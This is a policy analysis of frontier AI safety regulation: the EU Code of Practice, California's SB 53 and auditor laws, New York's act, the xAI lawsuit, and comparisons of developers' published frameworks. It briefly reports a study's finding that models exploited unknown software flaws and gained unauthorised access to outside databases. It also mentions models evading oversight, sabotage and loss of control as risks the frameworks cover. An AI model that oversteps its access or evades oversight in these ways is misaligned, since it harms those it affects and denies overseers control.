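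These reasons apply much less to thresholds, criteria for acceptable risk and the general reasoning behind a release. If a company discloses that it adds safeguards at a score of 60%, other experts can argue that the limit should be 40%, and the disclosure does not help anyone build a weapon. Even a sensitive argument usually has parts that a company can publish safely, as Larkfield's first version shows.

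In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, legal fellow Stephany Kim argues that the companies that build AI systems should not also decide what the public may know about them. Kim was writing about training data, but redactions raise the same conflict of interest, because the person who decides whether one is necessary works for the company that the missing text might embarrass.

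Secrecy about incidents can also keep other developers from learning about dangers they share. The Code may require a company to revise its Model Report after a rival's incident, but the company cannot do so if it has not heard about the incident. The AI Office can help by passing relevant information to signatories, who must then take it into account when they identify risks. In California, an incident that Cal OES reviews in January 2027 might not appear in a yearly report, even anonymously, until January 2028.

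Redactions often stay in place long after the need for secrecy has ended. Larkfield might fix its filter within a week, after which the method would be harmless, but the law does not require it to restore the redacted text. Developers already have to review their frameworks once a year, and the states could require them to review their redactions at the same time. This would add little work because they have to keep the full text anyway.

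### How a lawsuit over training data could reach safety documents

A lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, could limit how much any American state can make AI companies disclose. It concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics that the summary must cover, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted material and when the developer collected it. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022.

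xAI sued in the last days of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". On 4 March 2026, the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the two sides on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the original case until the appeal ends. The appeal is only about temporary relief, but the court's reasoning could shape later cases about other disclosure laws.

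xAI claims, among other things, that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. Trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Sokhansanj explains that the claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI's argument is therefore stronger for models it released before the legislature passed AB 2013.

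xAI must also show that a high-level summary would reveal a secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published general summaries without suing, and xAI itself has posted one that names only broad groups of data. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish.

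This claim would be harder to make against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from their safety documents. Sokhansanj calls that right a "safety valve". If lawmakers narrowed it to get fuller documents, they would make the law easier to challenge.

xAI's free speech claim is a greater threat to safety disclosures, since redaction does not answer it. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

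- **Strict scrutiny.** The state must show a compelling interest and a law that fits it narrowly. Laws rarely survive this test.
- **Intermediate scrutiny.** For commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must advance that interest directly without going further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test.** Named after a Supreme Court case, it allows the state to require factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that face this test survive.

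xAI wants strict scrutiny. Bernal applied the intermediate test, on the view that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. But he warned that xAI might still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions suggest which safety disclosures are most open to legal challenge. The court blocked a California law that required online companies to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. It objected that companies had to "opine on" those risks. In 2024 it also blocked mandatory reports on how social media companies handled hate speech and misinformation, while suggesting that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. Courts have also struck down mandatory cancer warnings for chemicals whose danger scientists disputed.

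SB 53's requirement to list the languages a model supports should survive a legal challenge, because the list is a plain fact about a product. The framework is more open to challenge, but California could present it as a company's existing policy. The summary of catastrophic risk assessments is probably the hardest part to defend, because experts disagree about these risks and the state, not the company, defines what counts as catastrophic. California's best reply would be that the developer only has to report the assessments it made under its own framework and can state in them that the risk is negligible.

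A duty to justify a model's safety, like the one in the EU's Code, would be harder to defend in an American court than a duty to disclose facts, because it requires a judgement about an uncertain danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. Following that advice would help disclosure laws survive in court, but it would also steer states away from requiring anything like a safety case. New York's new office would run more legal risk if it required developers to publish their reasons for releasing a model than if it required only test scores.

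In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting the state, predicts that the courts will favour California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the brief, rates xAI's chances as "pretty low" but thinks a broad defeat would rule out public transparency as an approach for Congress and the states. Even a ruling that adopted the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue, and they could ask courts to suspend other laws during those cases.

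If a court struck down SB 53's duty to publish, the rest of the law could survive, because the act keeps its other provisions in force if one is held invalid. Developers could still have to send incident reports and summaries of internal use to Cal OES, but the public would no longer have a right to see the frameworks and transparency reports.

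## Who checks the documents, and with what powers

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to test models itself, and the European Commission can fine a developer or order its model off the market. California and New York rely mainly on their attorneys general, who can seek penalties in court after a developer breaks a rule. None of the three regimes requires a regulator to approve a safety document before the developer releases the model.

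| | EU | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the confidential filings | AI Office | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can seek or impose the main penalties | Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Right to test a model | Yes | Not in SB 53 | Not in the act |
| Officials can order a model off the market | Yes | No | No |
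| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act makes the Commission the sole enforcer of its rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out most of the enforcement. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents the Act calls for and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

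Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. In the invented biology example, officials who doubted that the company's staff closed every gap in the filter within three days could send their own testers to check.

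If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer may instead offer its own remedies, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

The Commission can fine developers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, mislead officials, refuse access to a model or ignore a required measure. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must hear the developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

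These fines apply to breaches of the Act, not of the Code. To fine a signatory whose Model Report had a gap in its reasoning, the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed in a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The gap would be good evidence of that failure, but would not be enough to prove it.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. It can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been treated as such. The Commission may use its powers in response, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a right to complain to the AI Office.

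According to the Commission, the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. They handle all of the office's work, including research policy and the rest of the AI Act, so the number who can examine a biology test or a claim about cybersecurity is much smaller. The panel and outside experts can provide some of the missing expertise, provided they have no ties to the company concerned.

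### Developers that have not signed the Code

A developer that has not signed the Code faces the same maximum fine as a signatory. It does not have to write a Model Report, but it must keep the technical documentation that Article 53 of the Act requires and supply it on request.

In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission says it expects a developer that has not signed the Code of Practice to explain how it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that such a developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the developer works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

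This gives companies a reason to sign, but it also adds to the AI Office's work. Officials can learn from a signatory's report which assumptions the company relies on. With other developers, they may have to work out which questions to ask, which can be slow if the company volunteers little.

### California's divided supervision

Under California's SB 53, Cal OES receives incident reports and the summaries of internal use, but only the attorney general can sue. An August 2025 draft of the bill put the attorney general in charge of the reporting system and gave that office authority to review what developers sent, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Under the final law, the attorney general may never see a worrying summary sent to Cal OES.

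Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces the penalty section. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the law;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

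The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The section has no rule for counting violations. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, promised outside testing for every release and skipped it for five models. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if that counts as one violation, or $5 million (0.25% of its revenue) if it counts as five. The EU's limit of 3% of revenue would be $60 million.

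The section provides no penalty for smaller frontier developers, but the legislature acknowledged in its findings that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need more legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

SB 53 gives neither office a right to test a model. The attorney general can use general investigative powers to subpoena records, but needs staff who can understand them. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These specialists would not work on frontier models alone, because Bonta's office also enforces California's other AI laws, on subjects such as companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated images.

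### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 has two bans on "materially false or misleading" statements, one about catastrophic risk and the other about a developer's compliance with its own framework. A statement is material, roughly, if it is important enough to affect what a reasonable person would think or do. The bans cover statements outside the required documents too, including those in blog posts and interviews.

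To qualify for the exception, a statement must be both reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield's model Heron 3 broke into a simulated network in 34% of attempts. Consider three ways in which an executive might come to tell a newspaper that the model "cannot carry out cyberattacks":

- The executive has seen the score. The statement is not in good faith, so the exception does not apply.
- The executive sincerely believes the claim but never asked for the test results. The statement may be in good faith, but it is probably unreasonable.
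- A competent team tested the model thoroughly and scored it at 0%, and outsiders later found a method that reached 34%. The exception should apply.

The third case matters because even careful tests can miss a model's abilities. Without the exception, a company that reported its results honestly could face a penalty whenever better methods proved it wrong. But the exception also gives some protection to a company that runs few tests, because it has fewer results that contradict its statements. The attorney general would have to argue that it was unreasonable for the company to speak so confidently on so little evidence.

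New York's act has the same bans and exception. The EU has no separate good-faith exception, but the Commission can fine a developer for misleading information only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that acts honestly and carefully should not be penalized for a mistake under any of the three regimes.

### Protection for employees

Employees can see what published documents leave out, such as a skipped test or an unreported result. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers to stop certain employees from reporting concerns or to punish those who do. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, the protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the act.

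SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law does not protect disclosures to journalists. An engineer on a product team who saw a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

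Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Starting on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report on employees' disclosures without identifying anyone.

An employee can sue a company that violates their rights. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that a company that loses may have to pay the employee's legal costs. But Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says the employee can win only those costs and injunctions, court orders to do or stop doing something. On that reading, the act would not compensate an employee for a damaged career, which is a serious weakness in an industry where a few companies do most of the hiring.

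New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

### New York's new office

New York has chosen a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to supervise its act. According to the New York State Assembly, the department regulates more than 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets, including over 1,900 insurance companies. It funds this work entirely by charging the firms it supervises. If the state funded the new AI office the same way, the office could grow without competing for general tax revenue.

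The department has experience with cybersecurity examinations, though not with AI models. PYMNTS, a financial news site, describes those examinations as aggressive and expects AI developers to face document-heavy reviews. Examiners with this background should be good at checking whether a company followed its own procedures for protecting model weights, but judging whether a test drew out a model's full capability takes different expertise.

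The department will write rules, receive filings and supervise developers, while the attorney general will seek the large civil penalties and has set up an AI unit to do so. Accounts of who will enforce the act differ. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", while PYMNTS says the attorney general will enforce the act.

Lawmakers cut the maximum for those penalties by nine-tenths, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). A first violation can now cost up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A developer that does not file its disclosure statement also owes $1,000 a day. Three violations of the main duties could cost at most $7 million. That would matter to a company just above the revenue threshold, but for one with tens of billions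 in revenue, a court's finding that it had broken its safety promises would probably hurt more than the penalty.

The office's power to write rules may matter more than the penalties, because the office can use the first filings to decide what later ones must contain.

### What nobody has to verify

Suppose Larkfield writes in its transparency report that an outside company took part in its cyberattack tests. No California official has to ask that company how much time it had or whether it agreed with Larkfield's conclusions. The attorney general could investigate, but would have little reason to if the report seemed plausible.

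The AI Office has the power to check much more, but it does not have to check every report, and it usually receives them too late to read them closely before the model's release.

There are good reasons to hesitate about requiring approval before release. A regulator with too few experts would either delay every model or approve documents it could not judge. After an accident, the developer could cite the approval in its defence.

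Independent audits avoid some of these problems, because the auditor checks the company's claims without officially approving a release. California and New York do not require these audits, but Illinois will from 2028.

An audit is also worth little if the auditor sees only public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that even the best current assessments of AI lack independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information, as is common in established industries. It proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to detect deception. Stating the level would help readers distinguish a week of testing from a year of access to the company's records.

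It also recommends auditing the whole organisation as well as individual systems. This would suit the American laws, which require a company to follow a framework that covers all its frontier models. An auditor who tested only Heron 3 could not discover that Larkfield's safety committee had approved every model without reading the results.

### California's laws on assessors and auditors

Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that begin to establish a profession of AI auditors, but neither requires any developer to hire an auditor.

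SB 813 creates a state designation for *independent verification organisations*, auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria and application rules by 1 January 2028. These organisations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. They must also report to the agency and the legislature every year on their standards, methods and funding sources.

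The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their findings go to the legislature. This could eventually help address the lack of any agreed standard for an adequate test or summary, which affects all the American documents.

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have done more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes drafts under which private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. A later draft would have created a state commission for AI standards and safety. The final law includes neither the certification system nor the commission.

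The presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have rewarded them for finding a lenient certifier. The final law is more cautious. In a lawsuit over harm, it treats an audit performed to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not decisive. The developer can still cite a good audit in its defence, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor.

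AB 1405, the other law, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit* without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so an audit of whether it did so would probably count, but an outside test of whether a model can help make a weapon might not.

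According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must:

- refuse work if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
- not audit systems that they designed or operated themselves;
- not assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the same company in the previous 12 months;
- keep the documents supporting their results for at least 10 years.

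An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

The audit report must cover the results and supporting documents. It must also describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the audit, and what the auditor could not assess, including gaps in access. This would answer many of the questions that a transparency report leaves open. But the auditor gives the report to the company, which does not have to publish it and could keep unfavorable findings private as long as its public statements were not misleading.

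The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. That is expensive for a register but cheap if the state later requires audits and needs competent people to carry them out. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the trade publication CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

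The office of the bill's author says SB 813 implements a central recommendation of Newsom's expert panel (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law does so only partly, because it sets out who is qualified to verify a company's claims but lets the company decide whether to have them verified.

### The Carnegie study of SB 53

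The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, describes the theory behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The study supports this approach as a way to learn about AI's risks before writing stricter rules, but argues that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

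It identifies three choices that California must make early: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports so that the most urgent get attention. It then calls on the state to:

- strengthen the system of organisations that can evaluate and assess AI;
- make sure that developers report enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

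SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to address the first recommendation. On the second, the study points out that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California's definition of a critical safety incident would miss many such cases, so it would not help much if Cal OES sorted reports better unless the legislature also widened the definition.

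The study is right that early disclosures can inform later rules, but SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose, and experts will not be easy to hire. One of the study's authors has since joined Cal OES, but another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides the states' AI laws.

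Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the executive branch's main attempts to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

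The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. Its case against the order is strong, because an instruction to federal officials does not bind a state legislature. But pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even without a court victory. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court ruled. Other states were less deterred, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

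The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would set national rules on transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting for the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal official could also issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations would cost up to $10 million each per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the official would have to justify the order. No state law covered here gives an official the power to issue such orders.

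In exchange, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. If the word "new" exempted existing laws, California could keep its framework rule but might not be able to add an audit requirement. Courts would also have to decide whether a rule that New York's office wrote under an existing act counted as new.

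On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach, *floor pre-emption*, in which the federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave more protective ones in force. This would be much better for the states, but it needs a way to compare laws that are each stronger in some respects. For example, if federal law required a detailed incident report within 15 days, it would be hard to say whether New York's requirement of a shorter report within 72 hours was more protective.

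The bill has made little visible progress. *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, listed no action after the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for the version that protects stronger state laws.

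## What developers have published and filed so far

Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's Code, and at least two have written new documents to comply with California's law. The documents they publish mostly describe their procedures and report results. The public cannot read the Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office, in which they are supposed to argue that a model's risks are acceptable.

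### Who signed the Code

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews (2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was shorter by September 2026, with 21 full signatories and one partial one:

- **Whole Code, best-known companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- **Whole Code, other companies:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.
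- **Safety and Security chapter only:** xAI.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. No Chinese company was among the original signatories, as TechInformed pointed out, and none of the main Chinese developers has signed since. At least one small firm, Accexible, was on the European Commission's list of signatories in April 2026 but not in September.

xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For systemic risk, it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google.

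Many of the signatories will never write a Model Report, because the safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, and most of the 21 are small or make specialised products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a company with no such model to sign the chapter anyway, as long as it names the models it will apply the measures to. The Commission also accepted that signatories might need time to implement all the measures, particularly those on cybersecurity.

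Some companies have published a safety policy without signing the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies on severe risk, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted 12 that had done so. Seven of the 12 have signed at least the Code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other five, G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA, have not.

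Mistral made the Seoul promise and signed the Code, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among six organisations that had published no framework. This does not prove that Mistral has broken the Code, which requires a public summary only where necessary.

### Meta's route to compliance

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The second complaint has some merit, since Article 55 of the Act does not mention risk tiers, safety margins or a 20-day testing period. But Article 55 still binds Meta, which now has to work out for itself how much assessment is enough.

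Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, even after the Commission clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, 2025). It does not appear to have explained publicly how it meets Article 55 without the Code. In July 2026 it signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but that code supports a different article of the Act and does not address systemic risk (PPC Land).

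Meta should owe the AI Office the same documents for Muse Wonder, released on 12 October 2026, whether or not it publishes the model's weights. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the documentation that Article 53 requires, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Muse Wonder almost certainly falls in that class if it matches ChatGPT and Claude, as Meta says it does. A later article, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026), suggests instead that Meta's duties under the Act would depend on whether it published the weights.

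### The frameworks published for California

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its plan 13 days before the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent almost five months after the law took effect. Until then, OpenAI's main public policy on severe risk was the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

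| Developer | Document | Date | New or existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | New, alongside the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | New, alongside the voluntary Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Updated by June 2026 | Existing policy, extended |
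| Meta | Safety framework | Fuller version by June 2026 | Builds on an earlier voluntary policy |
| xAI | Safety framework | Fuller version by June 2026 | Builds on an earlier voluntary policy |
| Amazon | Frontier safety policy | By December 2025 | Voluntary policy |
| Microsoft | Frontier safety policy | By December 2025 | Voluntary policy |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports updates by Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and links these updates to the approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

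To comply with SB 53, a company can use its existing policy, if that covers the law's ten topics, or write a separate document. The choice affects what the state can enforce, because breaking a promise made only in a voluntary policy does not in itself breach SB 53. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "critical" level, even if the company does not plan to release the model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equally explicit promise.

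OpenAI's compliance document is not completely separate from its Preparedness Framework, because it refers readers to an appendix of the framework for details of how the company decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal framework. OpenAI could reply that it cited the appendix only as further reading, not as a commitment.

### OpenAI's framework in detail

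OpenAI uses the same 20-page document in California and the EU. In California it is the company's complete frontier AI framework, while in the EU it is only a public summary of a fuller Framework. Where the document is vague, the AI Office may have the missing details, but California has no fuller version to enforce.

The table compares the document with the main things the Code requires in an EU Framework.

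| The Code's requirement | OpenAI's public document |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers for all four specified risks | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, all defined in words; none for manipulation |
| The safeguards needed at each tier | A general promise of "appropriate" safeguards, with no list for each tier |
| Reasons why the criteria keep risk acceptable | None |
| A safety margin | A promise to use one, with an example but no size |
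| A forecast of when models will pass the next tier | None |
| Whether outsiders influence decisions | OpenAI "may" seek outside advice |

OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds". A model reaches the second tier if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. One way to reach the third is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. These descriptions are specific enough to show what sort of attack OpenAI is worried about. But they include no test, score or success rate, so two competent teams could easily disagree about whether a model's help was "substantial".

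Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with unpublished numerical thresholds set in advance. A low score can help show that the model has not reached a tier. If the score is high, OpenAI considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and tests by outside companies, and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached the tier.

This procedure makes sense because a single test can be misleading. But it also means that a model could exceed all of OpenAI's numerical limits and OpenAI could still conclude, without breaking its framework, that the model had not reached the tier.

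The safety margin works against that. OpenAI treats the best performance it can get from a model in testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more. It also says it has treated models as being over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This cautious approach is probably better than a small fixed margin, but it depends on how hard the company tries to rule things out.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds enough safeguards, but it never states what those levels are. If a model reached the second cyber tier, readers could not tell from the document whether OpenAI would add a filter, require identity checks or release the model only to selected customers.

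OpenAI gives reasons mainly for what it leaves out. It says it concentrates on biological and chemical weapons because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because building nuclear weapons also requires materials and equipment that are hard to get. It argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on what many accounts do together. But monitoring can detect a campaign only once it has begun, and the Code requires signatories to assess the risk of manipulation before they release a model.

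OpenAI's document covers internal use only briefly. It applies to models deployed outside the company and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model evades oversight. OpenAI does not specify which cases. It says it may approve a model for internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not describe a separate review before extensive internal use, which is one of California's ten topics. The Future of Life Institute's index recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before it uses a model widely inside the company.

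OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also slightly narrower than the law's. California counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while OpenAI's figure is more than 50 deaths. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would therefore meet only California's threshold. OpenAI presents its figure as one example of severe harm, so the difference may be loose drafting rather than a deliberate exclusion.

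OpenAI has not marked any redactions in the document. It had little need to, because it left out the details it might otherwise have had to redact.

### How the other frameworks compare

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also uses tiers. It covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control, as well as weight protection and incident response. Anthropic's announcement does not list harmful manipulation, so its Framework for the AI Office has to add that risk.

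The Future of Life Institute commented on the frameworks of the main developers as of 3 June 2026. It criticised Anthropic for using qualitative thresholds and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Its comments on individual companies show other differences:

- **Google DeepMind** extended its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. But it remained unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.
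- **Meta** gave more detail than before about how it identifies risks and how harm might happen, but had no mechanism for auditing whether it follows the framework.
- **xAI** had no procedure that connected a breach of a threshold with a decision about release. The institute concluded that the thresholds were in effect not binding.

The criticism of xAI is the most serious, because a threshold achieves nothing if passing it has no consequences, however precise it is, while a vague threshold can still lead to action if people apply it carefully. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires it to specify the safeguards for each tier. If its Framework for the AI Office also leaves them out, xAI is not meeting that requirement.

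Developers defend leaving such matters open. Anthropic wants the law to set "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as experts come to agree on best practice. OpenAI likewise asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. These are fair arguments against a law that fixes one threshold for everyone, but they don't justify a company keeping its own current thresholds private, since it could publish the numbers and revise them later.

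### Documents about individual models

OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as two names for one document. According to its framework, OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which is called a transparency report under California law, and also publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards.

This cannot be quite right, because one is public and the other is confidential. In practice, OpenAI's system cards probably serve as its transparency reports. OpenAI also promises in its framework to write the justification that the Code's Measure 7.2 requires, including the conditions that would undermine it, but does not promise to publish this justification.

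The Code allows for public summaries of Model Reports, but it is unclear whether any developer has published one under that name. OpenAI's article on how it follows the Code mentions system cards, outside testers and its public specification of how models should behave. It neither links to a summary nor names any model for which the company has filed a report. A summary would not have to include the argument for release.

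Developers sometimes publish more than results. Anthropic, for example, went beyond what SB 53 requires when it admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold. This helped readers judge how much to trust the result, as a safety case would.

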